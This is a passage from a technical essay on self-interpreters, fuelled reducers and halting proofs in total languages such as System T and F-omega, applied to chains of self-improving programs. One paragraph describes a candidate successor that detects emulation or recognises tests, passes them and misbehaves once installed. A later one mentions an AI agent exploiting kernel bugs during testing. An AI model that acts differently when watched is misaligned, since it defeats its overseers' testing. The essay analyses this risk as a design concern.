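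András Kovács objected in the comments that nothing in such a pair proves it came from quoting a program. Someone could pair the text "3 + 5" with the value 9, and the type checker would accept it. This would be a serious flaw in a self-improving system, because a candidate could pair the text of a harmless program with a different function. The checker would then inspect one program and the improver would install the other. Brown and Palsberg's richer representation avoids this problem because the same term is both inspected and run.

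The other comments disagree about whether the definition is too loose or too strict. Dan Doel argued that people usually mean a self-reducer when they say "self-interpreter", and that a self-recognizer does only half of that job. He at first doubted that a total language could have a self-reducer, because it would amount to proving inside the language that every program has a normal form. Such a proof would imply consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency. Doel was less sure in a second comment, because System F has a self-recognizer even for the type that has no values, and this looks like an even plainer statement of consistency.

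Another comment defended interpreters written in the "finally tagless" style, where a program's code is a function that takes the meanings of the language's constructs as inputs. Brown and Palsberg's representation works similarly. The commenter said Bauer's definition would exclude these interpreters even though they behave exactly as interpreters should.

Bauer asked readers for a better definition, and Verkleij later proposed one requirement, that a good representation should let programmers define new operations by cases, saying what to do for a variable, a function and an application. Guarded codes don't allow this, but Brown and Palsberg's richer ones allow many such operations.

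Verkleij's own self-reducer stores the code of each program's normal form beside the program's code, and is trivial in the same sense as Bauer's interpreter. He conjectures that every self-reducer for a strongly normalizing calculus is trivial. He suggests one might prove this by requiring a term, app, that combines the codes of M and N into the code of M N. With his codes, app would have to supply the normal form of M N, which means evaluating it. Storing answers in advance works only for programs that someone outside the language has already evaluated, and a self-improving system writes new programs.

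### Comparing typed codes

Typed codes also make a simple comparison impossible. Verkleij proves that no F-omega program can take two of Brown and Palsberg's codes, of any types, and determine whether they represent the same program.

No F-omega program can test whether two of Brown and Palsberg's codes are the same, because F-omega programs can take types as inputs but cannot inspect them. A program that takes two types and returns true or false must therefore give the same answer for every pair of types. Another program can take any type σ, represented in the way the codes require, and build the code of the identity function on σ. A comparison program would have to return true for two codes of the identity on numbers, and false if one of them were the identity on truth values. Combining it with the program that builds the codes would give a program that tells types apart, which is impossible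 in F-omega.

A program can easily check whether two programs have the same text by comparing the files character by character. An improver might need to check whether a candidate is just a copy of the improver or of a candidate that failed earlier, and text is better suited to that check.

### Text, with the type checker inside the interpreter

Ding and Zhang point out that everyday interpreters take text as input. GHCi, an interpreter for Haskell, for example, reads a string, type-checks it, and prints either a result or an error message. Ding and Zhang prove that F-omega can't express an interpreter of this kind for itself.

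Their codes are all numbers, and ill-typed programs have codes too. Let T be the type of numbers in F-omega. The argument concerns two functions:

```
interp ⌜e⌝  = ⌜normal form of e⌝,   if e is well typed
            = an error value,       otherwise

apply ⌜e⌝ x = ⌜e x⌝
```

The function apply takes the code of a program e and a number x and returns the code of e applied to x, which may be ill typed. Ding and Zhang consider it a natural companion to an interpreter, because with text it amounts to joining two pieces of source code. Now define, for any type τ:

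```
p = λx:T. λy:τ. interp (apply x x)
```

If F-omega could express interp and apply, p would be an ordinary program of type T → τ → T, and its code would have type T like every other code. So p ⌜p⌝ is well typed. The type checker had rejected the corresponding step in Brown and Palsberg's setting, but here it has no reason to. Let N be the normal form of p ⌜p⌝. Then:

```
p ⌜p⌝ = λy. interp (apply ⌜p⌝ ⌜p⌝)
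      = λy. interp ⌜p ⌜p⌝⌝
      = λy. ⌜N⌝
```

The last line is in normal form, so N must be the term λy. ⌜N⌝, which contains N's code rather than N itself. In the earlier argument, the equation v = λy. v required v to contain itself, which is impossible because the right-hand side is longer than the left.

That is still a contradiction if a code is always at least as long as the program it represents, as it is in ordinary numberings. F-omega writes the number n as a term with n copies of a variable, and a program's number is usually far larger than its length. In Greg Brown's numbering for System T, for example, the code of the program 1 is 64,800, and the code of 2 has 45,297 digits. However, Ding and Zhang require only that codes be in normal form and that different programs have different codes, which does not guarantee the contradiction. An artificial numbering could assign the number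 k to some program λy. k. The proof can avoid this by converting the answer's code back into a number and adding one, as Bauer's proof for System T does.

The result depends heavily on apply. If a program's code could be a number that combined the number of its text with the number of its normal form, or with an error marker for ill-typed programs, interp would be easy to write by Verkleij's trick, but F-omega could not express apply. Ding and Zhang leave open whether a cleaner definition could do without apply. An improver that writes programs by putting text together already has apply, so it cannot also have interp.

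F-omega can express its own type checker, because evaluating its types is no harder than evaluating simply typed terms, which can be done within a primitive recursive time limit. An F-omega program can therefore establish that a text is a well-typed F-omega program, and so that it halts, even though it cannot run every such program to the end.

An evaluator for all programs up to a fixed size is possible, but it can be much larger than the programs it evaluates. *The Solver's Paradox for SAT* (Rosko, 2025) studies a small language of logical formulas that read streams of bits, with proofs checked in Rocq. An evaluator written in that language for all programs of up to n bits must have at least (n − 4)(n + 2) bits, which is 997,992 bits when n is 1,000. The exact figure depends on how the language writes its programs, so it wouldn't carry over to F-omega. But if a similar bound held for a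 chain of successors, a million-bit improver could evaluate all candidates only up to about 1,000 bits, and a successor of that size could evaluate all candidates only up to about 30 bits.

### A reducer for System T that runs on fuel

Bauer's theorem for self-reducers says that System T has none that works on ordinary numerical codes. As Greg Brown explains, the proof needs System T programs for three simple operations:

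- encode turns a number n into the code of the program that just returns n.
- decode turns that code back into n.
- app turns the codes of two programs into the code of the first applied to the second.

If there were also a self-reducer, reduce, one could write:

```
g = λx. 1 + decode (reduce (app x (encode x)))
```

Given its own code, g assembles the code of g ⌜g⌝, reduces it to the code of some number m, decodes the result and returns 1 + m. But m is the value of g ⌜g⌝, so m = 1 + m, which is impossible.

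Brown gets around the theorem by giving the reducer fuel. His program r takes a number k and the code of a program e, and returns the code of e's normal form whenever k is at least F(e), the fuel that e needs. In the slides for his talk, *A Fuelled Self-Reducer For System T* (Brown, 2025), the reducer makes k passes through the whole program, each time starting with the innermost parts and rewriting whatever it can.

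For example, rec z s n is the System T program that starts from z and applies s to it n times. Adding 1 and 1 with it takes two passes:

```
fuel 0:  rec 1 (λx. x + 1) 1
fuel 1:  (λx. x + 1) (rec 1 (λx. x + 1) 0)
fuel 2:  2
```

More fuel does not change the result, because 2 is in normal form. With too little fuel, the reducer returns a partly evaluated program, which the caller can recognize by checking for parts that can still be reduced. In McBride's use of fuel, by contrast, a run that stops too early returns only a failure.

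Brown's definition requires the reducer to return the right answer for every amount of fuel from F(e) up. Otherwise, F(e) could be the code of the answer, and the reducer could ignore the program and return its fuel.

The remaining problem is how much fuel to supply. Suppose a System T program, bound, could take the code of any program e and return a number at least as large as F(e). Then one could write:

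```
reduce = λx. r (bound x) x
```

This program always has enough fuel, so it would be a self-reducer without fuel, which Bauer's theorem rules out. Therefore, no System T program can compute, for every System T program, an upper bound on the fuel that program needs. Brown's reducer works on structured data rather than numbers, but System T can translate between the two, so the theorem still applies.

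The theorem doesn't rule out finding enough fuel for a particular program, since some number is always large enough. Brown notes that the difficulty lies in applying one program to another. Both may be in normal form, and so need no fuel, while the application takes an enormous number of steps.

Brown built the reducer by generating it with 75 kibibytes of code in Idris, whose type checker guaranteed that the result was well typed. A condensed version of the reducer takes up 336 kibibytes. Much of its size comes from System T having no data except numbers and functions. A list becomes a function from positions to items. A program tree becomes the position of its root, a limit on its depth, and a function that returns each node's contents and the positions of its branches. The depth limit is needed because System T can recurse only on numbers, so a program has to know in advance how many layers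 it may need to visit.

In Brown's list of 12 self-reducers since 1985, his is the only one in a language without unrestricted recursion, and the only one that uses fuel. He says it is an open problem whether any consistent language with dependent types (types that can mention values) has a self-reducer.

### When a successor arrives as text

Suppose an improver written in F-omega receives the text of a candidate successor, also in F-omega. The table shows what the improver can do with the text of every possible candidate.

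| Task | Possible inside F-omega? |
|---|---|
| Check that the text is well typed | yes |
| Measure it, edit it or compare it with another text | yes |
| Compile it | yes |
| Run it for a set number of steps | yes |
| Run it to the end | no |
| Convert it into a typed code for unquote | no |

The last row follows from Bauer's theorem. An improver that reads text and writes the text of its successor has type T → T. Suppose an F-omega program, parse, could turn the text of any program of this type into its typed code, and returned some default code for any other text. Then unquote (parse x) would be a self-recognizer for programs of type T → T, with plain text as their codes. A self-recognizer for this one type is enough for Bauer's argument to produce a number equal to itself plus one, which is impossible. The routine that turns text into typed codes therefore has to stay outside the language.

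An improver can replace itself without doing either of the impossible tasks, but it may benefit from testing a candidate first. *Emulation-Completeness of Programming Languages* (2026) distinguishes between running a program with a built-in evaluator and emulating it, which means keeping an explicit record of the program's state and updating it step by step. A fuelled reducer is a form of emulation. It is slower than a built-in evaluator, but the improver can stop after any step and examine how far the candidate has got.

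Some programs detect emulation from differences in timing, memory use or errors and then behave differently. A candidate that did this could pass its tests and misbehave once installed. Total languages offer some protection, since the output of a program in F-omega depends only on its input. The candidate cannot measure how long its own steps take unless it receives a clock reading as input. It could still recognize a test from the test's content.

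The fuel theorem rules out a general formula for how long a test should run. The improver can instead require whoever writes a candidate, which may be the improver itself, to state how many passes the candidate needs on each test input. The improver rejects any number above its budget and otherwise runs the test for that many passes. If the number was too low, the reducer returns a program that is not yet in normal form, and the improver can reject the candidate or allow it more passes.

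## Whether an improver can prove that its successors will halt

A type checker can confirm that a successor is a well-typed System T program, but a separate theorem is needed to show that all programs the checker accepts will halt. Logicians have proved such theorems for System T, System F and F-omega, so a designer can rely on them. An improver may need to prove one itself, for example to replace its checker, or if it installs only successors that it can prove trustworthy. But the logical theory that matches a language in strength cannot prove that all the language's programs halt.

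### Why Peano arithmetic cannot prove that every System T program halts

The obvious approach is to show that if two programs halt, then applying one to the other also halts. This is false in general. The untyped function λx. x x has nothing left to evaluate, but it loops forever when applied to itself. The standard remedy, which Saurin (2024) sets out in *Second-order quantification and fixed-points in logic*, is to prove a stronger property called reducibility, whose definition depends on the program's type:

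- A program of type Nat is reducible if every way of evaluating it ends.
- A program of type σ → τ is reducible if applying it to any reducible program of type σ gives a reducible program of type τ.

The proof shows that every well-typed program is reducible and that every reducible program is strongly normalizing. The case for applications, which the obvious approach could not handle, follows directly from the definition of reducibility.

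Peano arithmetic can define reducibility for any one type, but the definition gets longer as the type gets more complex. For Nat → Nat it begins "for every reducible program of type Nat", and for (Nat → Nat) → Nat it needs another "for every" around that. System T's types can be arbitrarily complex, and a formula has a fixed number of these phrases, so no single formula covers every type. Any given program uses only finitely many types, so Peano arithmetic can prove that it halts, but this method doesn't give a single proof that all programs halt.

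No other method does either. The argument uses the fact that System T computes exactly the functions that Peano arithmetic proves total:

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that every System T program halts.
2. It would then also prove that an interpreter for System T always halts, since the interpreter only has to evaluate a program until nothing is left to do.
3. The interpreter's function would be provably total in Peano arithmetic, so some System T program would compute it.
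4. By the diagonal argument, no System T program does.

The same thing happens with LOOP. The proof that every LOOP program halts uses induction on the statement "P halts on every input", meaning that for every input there is a finished run. The theory that matches LOOP does not allow induction on statements this complex, so it cannot carry out the proof, but Peano arithmetic can.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also implies that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that System T is normalizing. In 1958 Gödel showed how to translate proofs in Peano arithmetic into System T. This translation would turn a proof of 0 = 1 into a proof that the programs 0 and 1 have the same value. If every program has exactly one normal form, this is impossible, because 0 and 1 are already different normal forms. A proof that System T is normalizing therefore yields a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent,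 and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

The connection is more direct in languages where proofs are programs. In System F, a program of type ∀α. α could produce a value of any type, so this type corresponds to a false statement. No program in normal form has this type, so if every program has a normal form, no program has the type and the logic cannot prove the false statement. System F is thus related to second-order arithmetic as System T is to Peano arithmetic.

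### Induction up to epsilon-zero

For System T, the missing principle is a longer form of induction, up to the ordinal ε₀ (epsilon-zero). This is the first ordinal beyond all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The proof of Goodstein's theorem used ordinals below ε₀, such as ω²·2 + ω + 5 and ω^ω. Induction up to ε₀ proves a statement for every ordinal below ε₀ by showing that it holds for each one whenever it holds for all smaller ones. Although these ordinals can be infinite, each has a finite expression, and a program can compare two expressions to tell which ordinal is smaller.

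Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic using induction up to the ordinal ε₀ and otherwise only elementary reasoning. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove induction up to ε₀. Gentzen later showed that Peano arithmetic can prove induction up to each smaller ordinal, as lecture notes by Pohlers explain.

In *How is it that infinitary methods can be applied to finitary mathematics?*, Weiermann (1998) assigns each System T program a whole number that gets smaller with every step of evaluation, so a program with the number 40 must finish within 40 steps. A fuelled reducer could use these numbers as its fuel, so no System T program can compute them. A program outside System T can compute them by recursion on ordinals below ε₀, and the proof that it always halts uses induction up to ε₀.

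A much stronger system can prove theorems of this kind without a special axiom. *A Modular Lean 4 Framework for Confluence and Strong Normalization* (2025) uses Lean to prove strong normalization for the simply typed lambda calculus with pairs and alternatives. The library proves 497 theorems without adding axioms to Lean, and its developers plan to cover System F next.

Lean can prove much more. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) proves in Lean that ZF, the usual set theory without the axiom of choice, is consistent, assuming only that every statement is either true or false. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean proves the same statements of second-order arithmetic as set theory with an added axiom that there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are very large sets. An improver that reasons in Lean could therefore prove that every program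 in System T, System F or F-omega halts, and write its successors in any of them, but it could not prove the same about the programs that Lean accepts.

### Proof assistants that verify themselves

A proof assistant checks every proof with a small program called its kernel. A bug in the kernel can make it accept a false statement. Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2024) report in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* that Rocq's kernel has had about one critical bug a year. In their project, MetaCoq (now MetaRocq), they wrote a new type checker in Rocq and proved, also in Rocq, that it accepts a program exactly when the language's formal rules allow it.

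This type checker has to evaluate programs because types in Rocq can mention values. For instance, it must work out that lists of length 2 + 2 and lists of length 4 have the same type. Rocq accepts only recursive functions that halt, so the type checker's definition depends on a guarantee that evaluating a well-typed program always ends. Sozeau and colleagues assume this guarantee, called strong normalization, because Gödel's theorem rules out proving it inside Rocq. They describe the result as a move from a trusted code base to a trusted theory base, since users still have to trust the rules the type checker enforces but no longer its code.

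The project's 2024 version leaves out Rocq's module system and two smaller features. Carneiro (2024) notes in *Lean4Lean* that the project also took as an axiom the part of the kernel that checks recursive definitions. It had therefore not verified the check that stops programmers from writing endless recursion. By 2026, according to a copy of its documentation on Gitpedia, the project had a test that applied its verified erasure routine to the type checker and to the routine itself. Erasure strips out types and proofs to leave runnable code. The project still assumes strong normalization, which Rocq cannot prove for its own full language unless Rocq is inconsistent.

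Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a type checker for Lean written in Lean. He could not assume strong normalization, because it is false for Lean. Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel constructed a proof whose evaluation never ends, and Carneiro shows that a similar construction can make the type checker loop while comparing two ordinary numbers. This does not make Lean inconsistent, because the argument for its consistency relies on a model built from sets rather than on normalization. It also does not make compiled programs loop, because the compiler discards proofs.

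Lean4Lean avoids such loops by using fuel, a limit on how deeply certain kinds of calls can nest. It stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls, which is enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Running out of fuel can make it reject a valid proof but never accept an invalid one.

The version that Carneiro published in 2026 proves parts of the type checker correct, and the work exposed a bug in Lean's official kernel. It still depends on conjectures, such as that any two types of the same expression are equal. Carneiro had published a proof of this in 2019, but one of its lemmas was wrong. The theory of inductive types, Lean's general form of data types, was also incomplete.

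That gap mattered in July 2026, when Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that a certain simple loop ends for every starting number. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's official kernel had failed to check one part of some inductive types. Lean4Lean, a second kernel, contained the same mistake because it had copied the official method. A week-old version of a third kernel, nanoda, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug.

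In October 2026, Lean began to ship with con-leche, a kernel that is written in Lean and has a consistency proof. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, and it assumes that this set theory is consistent. De Moura expected Lean4Lean to be fully verified within a few months. Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche* how Lean users turned to con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

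A proof that a program halts can be trusted only if the theory behind it is sound, meaning that what the theory proves is true. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that consistency is enough for theorems that something never happens, because a counterexample would be a finite calculation that contradicts the theorem. Other theorems require soundness. For example, adding to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent produces a theory that is still consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. But this theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will halt, when in fact the program runs forever. An improver that accepts halting proofs checked by con-leche therefore needs the underlying set theory to prove only true statements about whole numbers.

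There is also some circularity, because the official kernel checked con-leche's own proof. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* mentions three soundness problems that AI testing uncovered in that kernel before a later release. An OpenAI agent used one of them to prove a contradiction in two different ways. The paper suggests rechecking proofs with an independent verifier, proving the kernel correct in a further theory, or keeping the kernel small enough for people to check. Lean's developers have followed the first suggestion by offering a command that runs several kernels on the same proof. One of these kernels is a Rust translation of con-leche, which guards against bugs in Lean's compiler.

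Sozeau (2021) notes in *Touring the MetaCoq Project* that proof assistants based on higher-order logic had been used to verify themselves earlier. In 2006 John Harrison used one of them, HOL Light, to prove that its logic, minus the axiom that an infinite set exists, is consistent. He also proved the full logic consistent by adding a new axiom to the logic used for the proof. A chain of successors requires the same choice between weakening the logic under study and strengthening the logic used to study it.

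### Löb's theorem and chains that grow weaker

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such chains in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agents act only on proof. Applied to halting, this means that an improver reasons in some theory S and installs a program only if it has a proof in S that the program halts. Suppose it considers a successor that will follow the same rule. The improver does not know which programs the successor will install, so to approve the successor it needs a general principle:

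```
for every program r, if S proves that r halts, then r halts
```

By Löb's theorem, if S proves "if S proves φ, then φ" for a statement φ, then S proves φ. The proof adds the negation of φ to S as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that S does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true, contradicting the new axiom. But S does not prove φ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, which means that S proves φ.

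If S could prove the general principle, it would therefore prove that every program halts, including those that loop forever. The improver can approve a successor only if the successor relies on a weaker theory that S can prove sound. That successor can approve only successors with a still weaker theory. For example, an improver that reasons in Peano arithmetic can approve a successor that installs any LOOP program. If that successor reasons in the theory that matches LOOP, it can justify installing programs with loops nested at most, say, ten deep, but not LOOP programs in general.

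The same obstacle limits proofs about System T. Peano arithmetic can prove that for every System T program there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that the program halts, but it cannot conclude from this that every System T program halts. An improver that writes System T programs can therefore use Peano arithmetic to prove that any particular candidate halts, but not that all the candidates its successors might accept will halt.

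The obstacle applies only if each improver has to justify its successor's rule. If a fixed outer loop checks that each successor is a System T program, the designers can prove once, using induction up to ε₀, that every program in the chain will halt. The successors need not become weaker, because they don't have to prove anything about the checker, but they also can't replace it or move to a more expressive language.

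Another reply is to stop requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, but the paper sketches results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Seeking Collaborators* reports losing interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because the probabilistic results seem strong enough.

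If the halting proofs of all later generations rely on S, an improver that is 99% sure that S is sound can be 99% sure that all of those proofs are right, because the doubt about S does not grow with each generation. But independent risks accumulate. If each replacement has a separate 0.1% chance of failing because of a faulty kernel or a hardware error, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 generations is about 63%.

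### Adding an assumption at each generation

A chain can also grow stronger if each generation adopts a new axiom that its predecessor could not prove. One such series of theories is:

```
S₀   = Peano arithmetic
Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ + "every program that Sₙ proves to halt does halt"
```

Suppose generation n accepts a candidate only if it comes with a proof in Sₙ that it halts on every input. Checking a proof takes finite work, so generation n can always tell whether a candidate meets this rule. S₁ proves that every System T program halts, because Peano arithmetic proves that each one has a halting proof. Generation 1 can therefore accept an interpreter for System T, which generation 0 could not. By the same reasoning, it can accept a program for Goodstein's function, because Peano arithmetic proves that the sequence ends from each particular starting number.

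If Peano arithmetic's halting proofs are correct, every added axiom is true, so people who trust Peano arithmetic have good reason to trust every theory in the series. But Sₙ cannot prove the next axiom, so the designers have to build the rule for adding axioms into the checker.

Letting the improver choose its own axioms would be much riskier, because the checker could then accept a successor that loops, which the restriction was meant to prevent. Testing the axioms for consistency would not be enough, even if it were possible. Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent is a consistent theory, but it proves that a certain looping program halts. No algorithm can recognize all false axioms of this sort.

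We can extend the series past the finite stages by combining every Sₙ into a single theory, adding an axiom that this theory's halting proofs are correct, and continuing from there, numbering the stages with ordinals. A program needs a notation for these ordinals, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a proposed notation stands for an ordinal.

### Alexander's ordinal argument

In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) uses this difficulty to argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) working alone cannot create a more intelligent one, in a particular sense of "intelligent". The Knight-Darwin Law is the biological principle that no line of organisms can reproduce forever by self-fertilization.

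In Alexander's system, a program is an ordinal notation if and only if all its outputs are ordinal notations. He takes the smallest set of programs that fits this description, which excludes a program that prints its own text. Each notation stands for the smallest ordinal above those of its outputs:

| Program | Ordinal |
|---|---|
| stops without printing anything | 0 |
| prints the program for 0 | 1 |
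| prints the program for 1 | 2 |
| prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever | ω |

The intelligence of a system X, written \|X\|, is the smallest ordinal above those of all the programs that X knows to be notations. Now suppose that X creates Y, that both are truthful, meaning that everything they know is true, and that X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. Then \|X\| is greater than \|Y\|:

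1. If someone told Y to list notations forever, it would produce some list.
2. X knows Y's code, so it can write a program P that prints the same list.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything on the list is a notation. It therefore knows that P is one too.
4. P stands for the smallest ordinal above everything on Y's list, which is \|Y\|. Since X knows that P is a notation, \|X\| must be greater.

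For example, if Y recognizes only the notations for finite numbers, then P stands for ω, and \|X\| is at least ω + 1. Since a decreasing sequence of ordinals cannot go on forever, a chain of such creations must end.

The argument heavily idealizes the systems by assuming that each one knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), an earlier and more formal treatment, acknowledges the objection that a creator knows its creation's code only at the moment of creation, after which the creation might learn new things from the world. It concludes only that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever more intelligent ones, is not a foregone conclusion.

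Alexander also grants that an AGI could print an exact copy of itself, which would be just as intelligent, but he argues that it could not know the copy was truthful, because it would then know the same about itself. He adds that his argument still holds if Y is too slow or too complicated for X to simulate, because X only has to reason about Y's code. He accepts that his measure captures just one aspect of intelligence, and that Y could be faster than X and better at solving practical problems. An improver might care more about those abilities than about recognizing large ordinals.

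The theorem also does not apply when two systems create a third and each keeps its part of the code secret from the other, because neither knows the whole program. This loophole is limited. If a single ancestor created both systems and could infer the new system's code and truthfulness from theirs, that ancestor still ranks above the new system. Splitting the code this way would also be a poor way to produce safe successors, since neither creator could check the complete program.

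The theorem barely constrains an improver whose successors belong to a total class, because the improver only needs to know that its successor will halt, and a program that always halts may still output false statements. The theorem becomes relevant if the improver also has to know that everything its successor believes is true, including its beliefs about which programs halt. The theorem doesn't apply to the series S₀, S₁, S₂ because Alexander's proof requires the creator to know that its creation is truthful, and no generation in the series knows this, since each takes its successor's new axiom on trust.

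## How much longer and slower programs become

A total language may be able to express a function but still be a poor choice for computing it, because every program for the function in that language is very long or very slow. An improver has to write, check and store its successors as well as run them, so both length and speed matter.

### Blum's size theorem

In *On the size of machines* (1967), Manuel Blum proved that there is no computable limit on how much longer programs can become when they must be written in a total language. The theorem covers any total language that has checkable membership and can express every finite table, meaning every function that returns 0 on all but finitely many inputs. For any increasing computable function g, such as g(k) = 2^k, there is a number k and a function f such that some unrestricted program for f has at most k characters, but every program for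 f in the total language has more than g(k) characters.

The proof is another version of the diagonal argument. Given k, a program can write out every text of up to g(k) characters and keep the texts that belong to the total language. Suppose this leaves N programs, p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. Define:

```
f(i) = pᵢ(i) + 1,   if i is less than N
     = 0,           otherwise
```

No program on the list computes f, because each pᵢ gives a different result from f on input i. Every program for f in the total language therefore has more than g(k) characters. Such programs exist, because f is a finite table and a program can list its values.

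An unrestricted program can compute f by following the definition directly. It makes the list, and if i is less than N, it runs pᵢ on i and adds one. It needs a checker and an interpreter for the total language, a program for g, and the number k. Only k varies, and it takes up a few digits. If the rest comes to 10,000 characters, setting k = 10,005 adds five digits, so the whole program has 10,005 characters. With g(k) = 2^k, every program for f in the total language has more than 2^10,005 characters, a number with 3,012 digits.

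The short program must run for a very long time on some inputs. Suppose that LOOP is the total language and that the short unrestricted program P for f always finished within t(x) steps, where t has a short LOOP program. A LOOP program could then compute f by computing t(x) and simulating P for that many steps. It would need only the program for t and a few lines for each instruction of P, making it far shorter than any LOOP program for f can be. P must therefore take more than t(x) steps on at least one input.

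P needs to be slow on only finitely many inputs, though, because finding N takes the same amount of work for every input, and the answer is always 0 from N up. By contrast, any program for a function that LOOP cannot express at all, such as Ackermann's, must be slow on infinitely many inputs.

### Harper's case against total languages

Robert Harper, who studies programming languages, used Blum's theorem to argue against total languages in his 2014 blog post *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems*. (Dan Christensen was quoting this post when he questioned the claim that no total language can interpret itself.) Harper compares System T with PCF, a similar language with unrestricted recursion. In PCF a programmer can write and run any recursive equation, but the computation may never end, as Harper's textbook explains in the chapter *System PCF of Recursive Functions*.

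His main example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which one can find by repeated subtraction. With a small change to cover equal numbers, his equations are:

```
gcd m 0 = m
gcd 0 n = n
gcd m n = gcd (m − n) n,   if m is at least n
        = gcd m (n − m),   otherwise
```

Each call lowers the sum of the two inputs, so the program always halts. But System T can't express it directly, because recursion in System T goes down by exactly one each time. A programmer can get around this by starting Turner's fuel at m + n and using one unit per call. Harper complains that every such encoding hides a timer that "goes down by ones", which makes the program slower than it should be. For 1,000 and 500, the equations need only two subtractions, but the timer starts at 1,500.

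Harper accepts that a better total language could avoid this problem, for example by storing numbers in binary and allowing recursion on half of a number, but Blum's theorem would still apply to that language. He says the gap in length arises because a program in a total language has to contain the proof that it halts, whereas a PCF programmer can prove this separately. If a language's designers fix in advance which termination arguments it accepts, some short programs will halt for reasons that take an enormous amount of text to express as one of those arguments.

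Blum's theorem guarantees only that bad cases exist, and they may never come up in practice. Harper grants this possibility, but he thinks the greatest common divisor shows that natural problems can be awkward too. He also mentions the Collatz program, which repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Whether it always halts had been an open problem for decades when he wrote. He agrees that the program is useless, but expects any proof that it halts to be long and unpleasant, and in a language like System T the program would have to include that proof in its code.

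The reply seems right for an improver's successors, because Blum's function is a problem only in that its short program is, on some inputs, slower than any reasonable time limit. A program that is never that slow has a LOOP counterpart of similar length. Ten nested loops of 256 rounds each give 2^80 rounds, and each round of the innermost loop can carry out one step of the original program. At a billion steps per second, 2^80 steps take 38 million years, so the LOOP version can do whatever the original could do on one real computer. This also works for the Collatz program, without any proof that the sequence reaches 1.

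A guarantee that a successor will halt within 38 million years is of very little use. An improver can set a useful time limit only by estimating how long the successor needs.

Harper also describes a way to keep the code short. In Nuprl, a proof assistant, programs are written in a language that allows infinite loops, and the proof that a program halts is "off to the side", where it doesn't affect the running time. Lean's well-founded recursion has the same advantage. Blum's theorem then applies to the code and the proof together, since the checker needs both. The code for f could be almost as short as the unrestricted program, but its halting proof would be enormous. An improver has to find and check the proof only once, and can delete it before running the successor.

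Some programs become longer for reasons unrelated to Blum's theorem. Greg Brown's self-reducer is one of them, and it would be shorter in a total language with more kinds of data than System T.

### The smaller of two numbers

The LOOP program with ten nested loops would always run all 2^80 rounds, because plain LOOP cannot leave a loop early. Much simpler programs have the same weakness.

A natural way to find the smaller of two numbers is to subtract 1 from each in turn until either reaches 0. This takes about as many rounds as the smaller number, so comparing 1 with 1,000 is quick. In 1991 Loïc Colson proved that no program built from the primitive recursion scheme can match this speed. Moschovakis notes in *On Primitive Recursive Algorithms and the Greatest Common Divisor Function* that such a program must take at least 1,000 steps on either min(1, 1000) or min(1000, 1).

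The reason is a property called ultimate obstinacy. Once a primitive recursive program starts counting down one of its inputs, it cannot switch to another. Crolard, Lacas and Valarcher (2005), in *On the expressive power of the Loop language*, sketch a proof of a similar result for System T under strict evaluation, which fully evaluates an input before passing it to a function. Apart from trivial programs, which return a constant or change one input by a fixed amount, every program that returns a number takes at least as many steps as the value of one particular input, whatever the other inputs are.

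If a program computes the minimum of two numbers and its first input has this property, then min(1000, 1) takes at least 1,000 steps, and if the second input has it, min(1, 1000) does. Crolard and colleagues extend the result to LOOP by translating LOOP programs into System T programs that follow the originals step by step.

Primitive recursive programs can be much slower even with better basic operations. Moschovakis allows programs to add, subtract, halve, compare two numbers and test whether a number is even, each in a single step, and to choose between cases. These are the operations in Stein's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which halves numbers whenever they are even and subtracts the smaller from the larger when both are odd. Its number of steps grows in proportion to the number of digits. Moschovakis proves that any primitive recursive program that computes the greatest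 common divisor with the same operations needs at least a number of steps proportional to the inputs themselves, for some arbitrarily large pairs of inputs. Doubling the number of digits therefore roughly doubles the work in Stein's algorithm, but can roughly square it in a primitive recursive program.

Moschovakis left open whether primitive recursion can match Euclid's algorithm when finding a remainder counts as a single step, and Lou van den Dries later gave a partial answer. Moschovakis concluded that we need more general forms of recursion even if we only care about primitive recursive functions. This matters more for a self-improving system than being unable to compute Ackermann's function, because a successor is much more likely to need to compute a minimum or a greatest common divisor.

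System T can do better, because its recursion can build functions:

```
min 0       = λm. 0
min (n + 1) = λm. 0,                    if m = 0
                  1 + min n (m − 1),    otherwise
```

Each round now takes one from both numbers:

```
min 1000 1
→ 1 + min 999 0
→ 1 + 0
→ 1
```

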